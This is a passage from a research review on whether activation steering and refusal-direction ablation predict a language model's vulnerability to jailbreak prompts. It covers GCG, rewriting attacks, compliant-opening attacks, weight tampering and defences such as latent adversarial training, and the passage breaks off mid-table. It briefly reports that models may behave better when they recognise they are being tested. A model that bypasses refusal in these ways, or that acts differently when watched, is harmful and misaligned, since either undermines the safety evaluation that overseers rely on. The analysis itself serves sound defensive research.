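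This shows that a few small, well-placed changes can undo a jailbreak, but not that each jailbreak has its own cause. The method searches separately for every prompt, so it would return a separate list of changes even if all the jailbreaks worked through the same mechanism. Researchers could test for different causes by applying the changes found for one jailbreak to another and checking whether they undo that one too.

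### How much depends on a single direction

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct estimate. They gave the same safety training to 1-billion-parameter models from separate pretraining runs, then recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Two models built on the same pretraining run were vulnerable to almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for two models from separate runs on the same data.

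The researchers then asked how much of this difference depends on the refusal direction. In the 12 models they studied most closely, jailbreak prompts that produced a larger component along this direction were less likely to get an answer, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.78. Squaring these correlations suggests that the component accounts for about 30% to 61% of the variation between prompts, which is substantial for a single measure but leaves much unexplained.

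To test causation, Chang and colleagues paired models from different runs. On every prompt, they set the first model's component along its own refusal direction to match the signal's strength in the second model. If vulnerability depended only on this component, the first model should then have failed on the same prompts as the second. In the first three pairs, the edit raised the correlation between the two models from 0.80–0.84 to about 0.90, where a full match would have been about 0.98. Over 12 pairs, it closed an average of 49% of the gap to a full match. Giving the same values to the wrong prompts made the models less alike, so the improvement did not come from changing the overall level of refusal.

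About half of the difference between these models therefore depends on how strongly each prompt activates one direction. The other half could involve other directions, or something that a single number per prompt can't capture. The estimate comes from small models trained on one dataset, and it measures refusal rather than harmful answers. It also depends on where the researchers made the edit. Editing at a late layer, starting from the last token before the reply, closed 49% of the gap. By that point, the model has done most of the computation that determines how it responds. The same kind of edit two layers and one token earlier closed only about 3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

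A late refusal signal can combine the effects of many earlier steps, so this result is compatible with attacks that all end in a weak refusal signal but reach it in different ways. Steering reproduces the weak signal much better than the steps that lead to it. When Chang and colleagues ablated each of the 12 models' own refusal directions, the share of plain harmful requests that the models did not refuse rose from 22–30% to 80–98%. All 12 were easy to steer, but an attacker could not have learned from this which prompts to use. Across the full set of models, when two models came from different runs on the same data, the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both only 27% of the time.

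## Can a prompt put a model into a steered state?

Jailbreak prompts and steering can both weaken refusal while producing quite different activations. Mishra and colleagues apply a stricter standard and ask whether any prompt can reproduce a steered activation exactly. They prove that, with probability 1, none can, and conclude that successful steering is not evidence that a model is vulnerable to prompts. The theorem is convincing, but it supports only part of that conclusion.

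### Why steered activations have no matching prompt

A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and every model has a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. The activations that prompts can produce at a given layer are therefore isolated points in a continuous space. Steering moves an activation off one of these points, almost certainly to a point that no prompt can produce.

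Mathematicians call a function surjective if every possible output comes from some input, and injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the function from prompts to activations is almost surely injective, so two different prompts never produce the same activation at their last tokens. Mishra and colleagues adapt that proof to show that steered activations fall outside the function's outputs:

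1. Choose a prompt s to steer and a candidate prompt s′ that might reproduce the result. Let g be the squared distance between the two activations, g(θ) = ‖a(s′) − (a(s) + v)‖². Here θ stands for the model's weights, v is the steering vector, and a(s) is the activation just before the addition of v. The candidate matches only if g(θ) = 0.
2. The model computes its activations from the weights through smooth operations such as multiplication and exponentials. This makes g a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that it equals a power series around every point.
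3. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. For example, x² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has probability 0 of being either.
4. To rule out that g is zero everywhere, the researchers construct one set of weights for which the two activations differ.
5. Randomly initialised weights therefore have probability 0 of producing a match, and training by gradient descent does not change this. There are only finitely many candidate prompts, so the probability that any of them matches is also 0.

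This argument is simplest when the steering vector is random. A difference-in-means vector needs its own proof because it depends on the same weights as the activations, and that relationship could produce a match. The same steps apply because averages and differences of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic. The proof assumes that each contrasting set has at least two prompts, that the prompts have different lengths, and that no position has the same token in every prompt in a set.

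Mishra and colleagues say that all practical sets of prompts meet these conditions. But prompts in chat format do not strictly meet the last condition, because they all begin and end with the same marker tokens. This gap in the proof can probably be fixed, since tokens that both sets share tend to cancel out in the simple models that the proof constructs.

An adversary could also force a match by setting v to the activation on s′ minus the activation on s, since adding v to the activation on s then gives exactly the activation on s′. The researchers prove that if the same vector remains in use, the match almost surely fails at the next token. A steered model can therefore pass through a state that a prompt can produce without following that prompt's activations from token to token.

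All three theorems concern activation addition, but Arditi and colleagues removed refusal by directional ablation. A similar argument should work for ablation, because a natural activation almost surely has a nonzero component along the refusal direction.

### Real training and finite precision

The theorems describe idealised models. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the injectivity result to other smooth training methods, including the widely used optimiser Adam, but doesn't cover some common practices, such as capping the size of updates and training with low-precision numbers. An engineer could also deliberately build a non-injective model, for instance by giving two tokens the same initial vector.

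Computers store activations at finite precision. An activation of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each can take 2^32,768 values, or about 10^9,864. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^10,214 prompts of 2,000 tokens, so some of them must share the same activation at their last token, and the map from prompts to activations cannot be strictly injective for long prompts at this precision.

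However, such coincidences seem extremely rare. Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons in six models and found none. Von Strauss found none in Llama 3 and Qwen models on the sampled prompts, even after rounding activations to 8 bits. At 4 bits, a modest number appeared, mostly in deeper layers. Mishra and colleagues say their theorems do not cover quantised models, which store numbers at reduced precision, but they got similar results when they repeated their experiments on a 4-bit version of one model.

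### Attempts to find a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues experimented on Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. They subtracted a refusal vector on 10 harmful requests and added a vector for an "evil" persona on 10 other questions. They then looked for prompts that would produce the same activations without steering.

Their main tool was an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the algorithm can work from left to right. It tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. The number of attempts grows linearly with the length of the prompt, whereas in a search over whole prompts it would grow exponentially.

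The algorithm recovered the original prompts from natural activations in all three models. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. This agrees with the theorem, but the test is much stricter than a jailbreak requires. The first token cannot attend to any other, so its activation at a given layer has only as many possible values as the vocabulary has tokens. Steering shifts this activation too, so the algorithm finds no match and stops. The algorithm also assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original. A jailbreak can be longer, and it can leave the first token's activation unchanged as long as it changes how the model begins its reply.

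The researchers also built a prompt from the token nearest to the steered activation at each position. Even at high steering strengths, this usually gave back the original prompt, which the model typically refused, as it does without steering. Distance between activations seems to depend mainly on which tokens the prompt contains, which makes it a poor guide to whether the model will comply.

In their other main test, Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the actual request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly. They infer that the examples and the steering vector bypass refusal by different means.

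The distances do not show whether the prompt reproduces steering's effect on refusal, because activations can differ in ways that don't affect refusal. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and only the first affects refusal. The plain request gives (5, 0), steering moves it to (0, 0), and adding examples to the prompt moves it to (0, 12). The activation with examples is then 12 away from the steered one, while the plain request is only 5 away, even though the examples and steering change refusal by the same amount. Dozens of extra examples would probably shift many unrelated coordinates whatever they contained, and the researchers did not report a comparison with harmless examples. Measuring the component along the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did for one attack string, would have been more informative.

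The success of the examples is also uncertain, because the researchers measured it by matching refusal phrases. One of the replies they print for 64 examples contains no refusal, but it describes a programme to promote a secure network, when the request was for a hacking tool.

In a smaller experiment, the prompt contained a reply generated under steering and an instruction to copy it. Llama reproduced the reply word for word, while its activations remained different from the steered ones. Copying gives an attacker nothing new, but the result shows that a model can produce identical text from different internal states.

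### Exact and approximate matches

A prompt could match a steered state in three senses. An exact match produces the same activation, a(P) = ã, where a(P) is the activation from prompt P and ã is the steered activation. An approximate match comes within a small distance ε, ‖a(P) − ã‖ ≤ ε. A behavioural match only has to make the model reply as it does under steering. The theorems rule out exact matches, but an attacker needs only a behavioural one.

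Showing that no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation reveals little about safety, because exact matches are so rare. Adding a vector a billion times shorter than the activation would also produce an activation that no prompt matches, but it would almost never change a word of the reply. Two paraphrases of a request also never share an activation, by the injectivity theorem, but a jailbreak that works on one is still some evidence about the other.

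Small differences in activations usually have small effects because the later layers are continuous functions. If the model always picks the most likely next token, every activation close enough to the steered one leads to the same choice, unless tokens are exactly tied for most likely. The theorem does not rule out prompts that produce activations this close. Similarly, a random number between 0 and 1 almost surely has infinitely many decimal places, but some number with 20 decimal places lies within 10⁻²⁰ of it.

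Prompts may not actually come that close. A cube in 2,048 dimensions has about 10^616 corners, and there are more possible prompts of 121 tokens than that. So there are enough prompts to come near a vast number of states, but the states they produce might all lie in a small part of the space. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate closeness to future work.

Their conclusion still holds in a limited form. Successful steering does not guarantee that a prompt with the same effect exists, so claims about prompts need to be tested with prompts. They are also right to caution that a researcher who studies a steered model may be observing computations that no prompt would trigger, and the researcher should check the findings on unsteered runs.

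Steering success can still be evidence about prompts, even though no prompt reproduces a steered activation. If models that are easy to steer also tend to be easy to jailbreak, steering results help predict how vulnerable a model is to jailbreak prompts. The theorem does not show whether this correlation exists, because it applies equally to robust and fragile models. The researchers' comparison of attack success across several models is more relevant to that question.

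In a figure caption, they write that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". They proved this for activations, but their copying experiment contradicts it if "behavior" means the text the model writes.

### When prompting and steering agree

Two papers from 2026 approach the relationship from the other side, by starting with a prompt and looking for steering that has the same effect. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treat an instruction in the prompt as a form of steering. They take a reply and compute its activations twice, once with an added instruction, such as one to flatter the user, and once without it. The difference at token i is the change that the instruction makes there:

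Δᵢ = (activation with the instruction) − (activation without it)

Adding one fixed vector to every token would have the same effect as the prompt at that layer if all these differences had the same direction and length. In the three models examined for personality traits, the lengths varied a great deal. Instructions had strong effects at some tokens, such as the ends of sentences and points where the reply could turn towards or away from the trait, and very little effect at others. For some formatting instructions, a single direction did not seem to be enough to capture the differences.

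Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained a steering method that sets its strength separately for each token. To check how well a method imitates an instruction, they computed

error = ‖Δ(instruction) − Δ(steering)‖ / ‖Δ(instruction)‖

which is 1 for a model without any steering. In Llama 3.2 3B, with instructions to flatter the user, steering at a single layer pushed the error above 1 at that layer. The steered activations were further from the instructed ones than unsteered activations were. In later layers the error fell below 1, so the rest of the network brought the steered model closer to the state that an instruction produces. Mishra and colleagues compared activations only at the layer they steered, where the mismatch may be unusually large.

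The researchers also compared different instructions for the same trait. From layer 10 onwards, activations differed more between equivalent instructions than between an instruction and the best steering method, which acted at every layer. Requiring identical activations would therefore be too strict, because even two equivalent prompts would fail that test.

An attention head, one small part of the model, outputs a weighted average of values copied from earlier tokens. Adding a token to the prompt adds one more value to this average. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives conditions under which changing an existing token has exactly the same effect on the head's output.

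For example, suppose an existing token has weight 1 and value 2, and an added prompt token would have weight 3 and value 6. Together they contribute 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 20 to the weighted sum, with a total weight of 4. Steering can replace both with a single token of weight 4 and value 5, because 4 × 5 = 20. This requires a direction in which steering can change the token's weight without changing its value, which the theorem assumes exists.

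The match is exact for one head at one token, with the rest of the context held fixed. As generation continues, the activation that reads from the context changes, and the error can grow in proportion to that activation's distance from the values where the match holds. In OLMo 3 7B, the error generally increased with the number of prompt tokens and steered tokens. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that the whole model behaves the same way under prompting and steering. Their theorem is compatible with Mishra and colleagues' theorem, which concerns complete activations.

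They also found, across four models and five tasks, that steering only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four, often kept much of the effect of steering the whole reply. In one example, the researchers steered a single token, and the model began its reply with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. A prompt may therefore need to imitate steering only at the start of a reply. However, the safety tests used steering to strengthen refusal, and removing refusal may require steering for longer.

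Another account links the two methods by their effects on behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model a language model as weighing whether to act out a concept, such as a narcissistic persona. In their model, steering changes the initial odds of the concept and examples in the prompt supply evidence for it. The two effects add up on a logarithmic scale:

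log odds = initial log odds + effect of steering + effect of examples

If the initial log odds are −4, the model shows the behaviour about 2% of the time. Steering that adds 2 raises this to 12%, examples in the prompt that add 3 raise it to 27%, and using both raises it to 73%. Enough examples can therefore raise the rate as much as a steering vector does. Adding the two effects in log odds predicted the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B with an average correlation of 0.98 on held-out data from five personas.

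Mishra and colleagues object that steering and examples are not equivalent, because they produce different activations. The formula can still hold, because it predicts only how often the model gives a certain answer. A more serious limitation is that Bigelow and colleagues used yes-or-no questions and chose personas they expected the model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples. Their results show that examples can replace steering where examples already work well, but not that some number of examples would undo refusal in a model trained to resist such examples.

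All three studies start with a prompt that works, or with behaviour that examples can produce. An attacker who has only a steering vector has to find text with the same effect, which is harder, and none of these results guarantees that such text exists.

### Reproducing a steering vector's effect through text

In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, Akar (2026) tested this harder direction by searching for text that would bring the activations just before the reply close to those a steering vector produces. Akar then checked whether the model behaved as it did under steering. The tests used four open models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters.

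Prompt text almost perfectly reproduced the effect of a vector that makes a model reply in German. With the text, Gemma 2 2B answered 86.7% of 30 requests in German, compared with 90% when Akar applied the vector itself. The other three models answered 96.7% to 100% of requests in German. This is a fairly easy case because nothing in a model's training is meant to prevent replies in German.

The results for a vector that suppresses refusal were weaker and depended heavily on the scoring. These are the rates for Gemma 2 2B on 22 harmful requests:

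| Intervention | Harmful according to the judge model | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Vector, strength 0.5 | 22.7% | 63.6% |
| Vector, strength 1.0 | 50.0% | 81.8% |
| Vector, strength 1.5 | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| Vector, strength 2.0 | 40.9% | 77.3% |
| Text imitating the vector at strength 1.0 | 27.3% | 90.9% |

The text suppressed refusal at least as well as the vector it imitated when replies were scored by phrase matching. The judge model counted 6 harmful replies from the text and 11 from the vector, but with so few requests that difference could easily be due to chance. Even a perfect imitation would probably have scored about 50%, because the vector itself scored no higher. Part of the gap between the German and refusal results therefore comes from the vector and the scoring, and the rest may arise because the vector is hard to reproduce through text.

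The vector was weak partly because Akar applied it only to the marker tokens between the request and the reply, at four layers. Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, ablated the refusal direction at every token and every layer. The thesis therefore does not show how much of that stronger intervention a prompt could reproduce.

Akar reports that some text matched the target activations closely but still failed to produce a harmful reply. The distance to the target was about as small for refusal as for German, although the success rates were very different. Imitating the vector was also no clear improvement on GCG, an ordinary prompt attack. It produced more harmful replies than GCG in Gemma 2 2B (27.3% against 13.6%) but fewer in Qwen3 1.7B (40.9% against 50.0%).

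Some of the shortfall comes from restricting the input to real tokens. In the German experiment, Akar also tried inputs made of vectors that need not correspond to any token. At a steering strength of 1.0, these raised the success rate in Gemma 2 2B from 53.3% to 96.7%. Replacing each vector with the nearest real token eliminated the effect.

This fits a theorem in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025), which shows that common transformer designs are almost always surjective if the input can be any sequence of vectors. This means that for any internal state, including a steered one, some sequence of vectors produces it. The gap that Mishra and colleagues identified therefore exists because prompts are text, and it offers no protection if an attacker can supply vectors directly. An attacker would need more than a chat window to do that, and Jiang and Haghtalab note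 that an input can exist without being practical to find.

Akar's search also needed access to the model's activations, although using the finished text did not. Attacking a closed model this way therefore depends on how well text found on another model transfers to it. Akar tested this with text fitted to about 20 harmful requests at once. In seven of ten tests on a different model, the judge rated 10% or fewer of the replies as harmful, about the rate for Akar's main models without any attack. The highest rate was 40%, for text transferred between two small Qwen models.

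## Does weakness to internal attacks predict weakness to prompts?

Models that are easy to steer might also tend to be easy to jailbreak with text, even if steering and prompts put them into different internal states. Steering would then be a useful test for models whose users can only send prompts. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors with white-box access find more problems, even in a system the public will only have black-box access to.

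### The case for a stress test

Prompt testing can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Testers can try only a tiny share of them, so the model may be able to give worse replies than any they find. Engineers design buildings to withstand several times the expected load, in case of loads they didn't foresee. Che and colleagues propose testing language models for a similar safety margin, by attacking the activations or weights and seeing whether the safety training holds.

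The argument relies on two inequalities:

worst reply found by testing prompts ≤ worst reply to any prompt ≤ worst reply under internal attack

The first always holds. The second holds only if the internal attack is at least as strong as every prompt, and evaluators need evidence for that. If it holds, a model that stays safe under the internal attack is also safe against prompts. But a model that fails the internal attack may still be safe against prompts, because the attack may be much stronger than any prompt.

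The stress-test argument therefore supports conclusions about models that pass. In steering experiments on refusal, models have mostly failed. To infer from those failures that prompts would also succeed, we would need evidence that models vulnerable to steering also tend to be vulnerable to prompts.

Refusal steering is also a narrow test, because it usually pushes a model's activations along one direction. A model could withstand it and still fail under a prompt that works in another way.

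In 2024, the evidence that robustness to internal attacks indicates robustness to ordinary inputs came from image models, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. Later work has added arguments on both sides. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that black-box results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Results from an edited model may not reflect that behavior.

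*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) formalizes the lower-bound problem for models that behave unsafely only in contexts testers rarely sample. If such a context comes up once in 10,000 tests, for example, 5,000 independent tests have about a 61% chance of missing it. The paper also proves that white-box probing can overcome this limit, but probing reads activations rather than changing them as steering does.

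Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives a newer argument for white-box access that has little to do with jailbreaks. It warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Anthropic has steered some of its own models to suppress internal signals of this recognition, and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Steering here is meant to make the test more like ordinary use, rather than harsher than ordinary use.

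### Recovering knowledge that models had unlearned

Che and colleagues tested the stress-test idea mainly on unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3 8B to remove hazardous biology knowledge, and measured that knowledge with multiple-choice questions. They saved eight versions of the model from each method, at regular points in training, and added one publicly released model, for 65 models.

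They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks. The prompt attacks included GCG, prompts rewritten by a second language model, and a prompt written by hand. Two of the tampering attacks perturbed the vectors inside the model. The other four changed its weights, one by pruning (deleting the least important weights) and three by fine-tuning.

Tampering restored much more of the model's accuracy than prompts did. The most successful unlearning method, representation rerouting, lowered accuracy from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. The prompt attacks were at a disadvantage, though, because each had to use the same text for every question.

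The success of each activation-level attack correlated with the success of the prompt attacks across the 65 models. This is the study's best evidence that internal attacks can predict weakness to prompts, but it is weaker than evidence from 65 independent models would be, because most of the models are successive versions from the same eight training runs. Che and colleagues do not treat their p-values as formal tests.

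Some of the correlation could also come from differences in how much each version's score can rise. A version saved early in training may still answer most of the questions correctly, so no attack can raise its score much, while every attack has room to raise a later version's score. This alone would make the attacks' results rise and fall together. Che and colleagues gave more weight to models that had lost the biology knowledge but kept their other abilities, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

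Fine-tuning gave the clearest support for the second inequality. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The researchers also used attacks from the UK AI Security Institute that the co-authors who built the defences could not see, and fine-tuning did at least as well as these on 60 models. The correlations were weaker in this test. Only pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text still clearly correlated with the institute's results, and the activation-level attacks did not.

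An upper bound can be correct but too high to be useful. For the model with representation rerouting, tampering reached 66% and prompts 28%, so an evaluator who saw only the tampering result would have greatly overestimated the risk from the study's prompt attacks.

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering results add anything for an evaluator who already has prompt results. They predicted the success of the worst prompt attack on each model from the success of four other attacks. When the four could include tampering attacks, the accuracy of the prediction rose from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. For the average prompt attack, tampering results brought no consistent gain. Prompt attacks predicted each other well, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering seems useful for warning of unusually bad cases, and it takes fairly little compute. The activation-level attacks needed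 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the model, while the prompt attack GCG needed at least 5,120 forward passes.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) cite the study in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* to argue that outside evaluators, who often get only black-box access, should get more access. The citation is reasonable because they are concerned with hidden capabilities, and the study mostly measured whether attacks could recover a hidden capability. Refusal is a different problem, because a model that refuses a request still has the knowledge to answer it.

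### The same comparison for refusal

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine existing versions of Llama-3 8B. Developers had trained eight of them to refuse harmful requests and the ninth to comply with everything. The researchers scored replies with the StrongREJECT method and found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and the success of the best prompt attack.

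They attribute this to the small number of models, and nine is too few to settle the question. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, so a true correlation of 0.5 would usually go undetected. The uncensored model also makes the comparison harder, because the researchers measured how much each attack increased harmful replies, and a model that already complies has little room for an increase.

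Tampering success did correlate with the success of Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs. This is encouraging for the stress-test idea because Cascade was stronger than the other prompt attacks. But the evidence again comes from nine models, and several other results were unclear.

The Cascade result also weakens the case for the second inequality. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five ordinary prompt attacks on all eight refusal-trained models, but tampering did not generally beat Cascade, the strongest text attack in the study. A model that withstood the study's internal attacks could therefore still have failed to refuse in a long conversation.

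The activation-level attacks were perturbations of limited size that the researchers optimised, using gradients, to produce the unwanted answers. In the biology tests, they applied these perturbations only to the tokens of a fixed introductory line. None of the attacks used refusal-direction steering, which tests one particular weakness. An optimised perturbation can exploit whatever weakness a model has, so the two methods could rank the same models differently.

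Every model in the study also derives from Llama-3 8B, so the results are evidence about how different kinds of training change one model, and may not hold for comparisons between model families.

### Steering and a simple text attack on seven models

In addition to their theorem about steered activations, Mishra and colleagues compared refusal steering with a text attack that makes the model's reply begin with a compliant word. They call this a black-box attack, but it works only where users can control how the reply starts, which not every chat service allows. They used 572 harmful requests from Arditi and colleagues and scored the replies by phrase matching.

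| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

In the last two rows, latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely while its activations are being perturbed, reduced the text attack's success rate from 92.8% to zero. It reduced steering's success rate only from 99.0% to 91.0%. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmarks report the success rates of steering and text attacks separately.

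Steering can succeed on the defended model where this text attack fails. But the comparison includes only one simple text attack, so it doesn't show that the model resists prompts in general. The model may also resist the attack partly because it refuses too many requests, including harmless ones. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) tested a released version of Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training, probably the same model. It answered only 20.8% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 94.8% for the original model.

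The scoring makes the absolute figures hard to interpret. With no attack, phrase matching counted 40% to 56% of replies as successes for four of the models. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B was 39.7%, yet Korznikov and colleagues, using a judge model and different requests, found that it complied with none of 100 harmful requests when unsteered. Some of Mishra and colleagues' requests may be mild enough for the model to answer, and their list of phrases may miss some refusals. The text attack is especially likely to cause scoring errors because it replaces the reply's opening words, where a refusal phrase would normally appear.

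Subtracting the score without an attack only partly solves the problem. *SoK* (2025), a review of prompt attacks and defences, reports that Ministral 8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain requests but only 24.8% on average under a set of prompt attacks. The attacks made the requests harder for the model to answer usefully. A low score under attack can therefore come from this difficulty as well as from good safety training.

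### Why scores near 100% cannot rank models

Steering succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in the six models without latent adversarial training, a difference of about 11 requests out of 572. The text attack's success rate varied much more, from 77.4% to 99.7%. Steering success barely differed between the models, so it cannot predict that variation. Gemma 3 1B was the most resistant of the six to the text attack, yet steering worked on every request.

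The seven-model table is weak evidence about how steering and prompts are related in general. The correlation between steering and the text attack is 0.94, but nearly all of it comes from the model with latent adversarial training, which has the lowest score in both columns. Without that model, the correlation is −0.25, and it depends on differences of one or two percentage points.

Scores near the ceiling can also hide differences between models. Suppose a small push along the refusal direction stops one model from refusing, while another model requires a push five times as large. At a high steering strength, both would score 100%. Researchers could distinguish them by gradually steering harder and recording the strength at which half of the refusals fail. They would need to measure that strength relative to something in each model, such as the distance between its average activations on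 harmful and harmless prompts.

Even scores well below the ceiling can be misleading when each training method is represented by one model. Chang and colleagues compared pretraining datasets by how often the resulting models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts. When they compared two datasets using one model from each, they got the reverse of the six-model ranking 23.4% of the time. A fair test of whether weakness to steering predicts weakness to prompts would therefore need many models, ideally with several training runs for each method.

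### The four combinations

A model can be weak or strong against steering, and weak or strong against prompts. Researchers have reported examples of all four combinations in versions of Llama 3 8B, although the last holds only for some attacks:

| Against steering | Against prompts | Version of Llama 3 8B | Steering success | Prompt attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | Original | 99.0% | 92.8% (compliant opening) |
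| Weak | Strong | Latent adversarial training | 91.0% | 0.0% (compliant opening) |
| Strong | Weak | Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 32.1% (rewriting) |
| Strong | Strong | RepBend | 4.8% | 0.6% (GCG) |

The first two rows come from Mishra and colleagues and the last two from Muhamed and colleagues, who ablated the refusal direction and averaged three judges' verdicts. Circuit-breaker training, also called representation rerouting, diverts the model's internal state when harmful content appears. RepBend also reshapes internal representations through training.

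The third combination most undermines steering as a stress test, because a model can pass the test and still be vulnerable to text. With circuit breakers, ablation almost never worked, but prompts repeatedly rewritten by a second language model succeeded about a third of the time. Similarly, in the single-direction experiment, when Llama-2 70B had its default system prompt, GCG did far better than removing the direction. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), which trains models to resist the removal of the refusal direction, warns that these models may still be vulnerable to prompts.

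A model's place in the table depends heavily on which attacks are used, and the same model could count as strong or weak against prompts. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, prompts written by people succeeded against the original Llama 3 8B 2.9% of the time, while GCG succeeded 27.7% of the time and rewriting 55.1%. RepBend stopped nearly all GCG attacks, but rewriting still succeeded 38.8% of the time. When the attacker recomputed the refusal direction after each ablation and removed the new one too, success against RepBend rose to as much as 58%. No defence they compared was strong against both the most effective prompt attacks and the most effective internal attacks.

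The version with latent adversarial training could even move to a different row. Muhamed and colleagues found that ablation succeeded against it only 6.8% of the time, while Mishra and colleagues report 91.0% for steering. The latter define steering as activation addition, which can change activations much more than ablation does, and their phrase matching would have counted any resulting gibberish as a success. But the defence may be weaker than the ablation result makes it look, because an automated search for edits to the model's weights found one that succeeded 82.3% of the time.

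Steering results did not reliably predict how the defences would rank against prompts either. Among the six trained defences that Muhamed and colleagues tested, Triplet was the weakest against ablation, which succeeded 18.1% of the time, but the strongest against GCG, which succeeded 0.4% of the time. Yu and colleagues' method trains a model to refuse even when its refusal direction is removed. Ablation succeeded against it only 4.4% of the time, but GCG succeeded 30.6% of the time, slightly more often than against the undefended model.

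These exceptions show that neither kind of weakness guarantees the other, but the two could still tend to occur together. All six trained defences reduced the success rate of ablation from 85.1% to below 20%, and that of rewriting from 55.1% to between 30% and 44%. Both reductions could have a common cause, since developers designed these defences to make harmful replies less likely in general. But with circuit breakers, jailbreaks written by people succeeded more often than before (8.2%, up from 2.9%), and so did harmful requests with no attack (11.3%, up from 3.8%).

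## Can training make refusal harder to steer away, and does that help against prompts?

Ordinary refusal training doesn't perturb the model's activations, so the model isn't trained to refuse when they are perturbed. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations to make the model comply, and trains it to refuse anyway. If jailbreak prompts succeed by disturbing the same activations, this training should also help against them.

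### Latent adversarial training

Each training example contains a harmful request, a refusal and a compliant reply. The model's preference for refusing is

z = log p(refusal) − log p(compliant reply)

and training alternates between two steps:

1. The inner search holds the weights fixed and looks for a perturbation δ, a vector added to the activations, that makes z as low as possible. The program runs the model, uses gradients to find out how a small change in δ would affect z, adjusts δ, and repeats. It keeps δ below a fixed length ε, because a long enough vector would wreck any reply.
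2. The outer update leaves δ in place and changes the weights so that the model prefers the refusal again.

As a formula, with θ for the weights and h for the activations, training looks for

max over θ of the average of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of z(h + δ) ]

The search has to start again after each update, since a perturbation that worked on the old weights may fail on the new ones. The method therefore takes more compute than ordinary fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues count 11 forward and 11 backward passes through the model, compared with one of each for ordinary fine-tuning.

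### Removing the refusal direction during training

Yu and colleagues replace the inner search with a known perturbation. Their method, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction from the activations on some of the harmful training requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway. The direction shifts as the weights change, so they recompute it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They also train on harmless conversations to preserve the model's other abilities. An average step takes 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, about a ninth of the computation that latent adversarial training needs.

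The shortcut makes sense if removing the refusal direction damages refusal almost as much as any perturbation could. The researchers tested this by comparing the direction with 99 random vectors of the same length, and found that directions from the last few layers ranked near the top for damage to refusal. This is a weak test because, in 4,096 dimensions, the best of 99 random vectors typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with the truly worst direction. The printed formulas also add the refusal direction instead of subtracting it, and use a score that falls as refusal becomes more likely. Under these formulas, a high rank would mean that the direction strengthens refusal. These may just be notation errors, but the results below are better evidence for the method than this test.

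These are attack success rates for two of the three models, averaged over three judge models:

| Model and training | GCG | Rewriting by a second model | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
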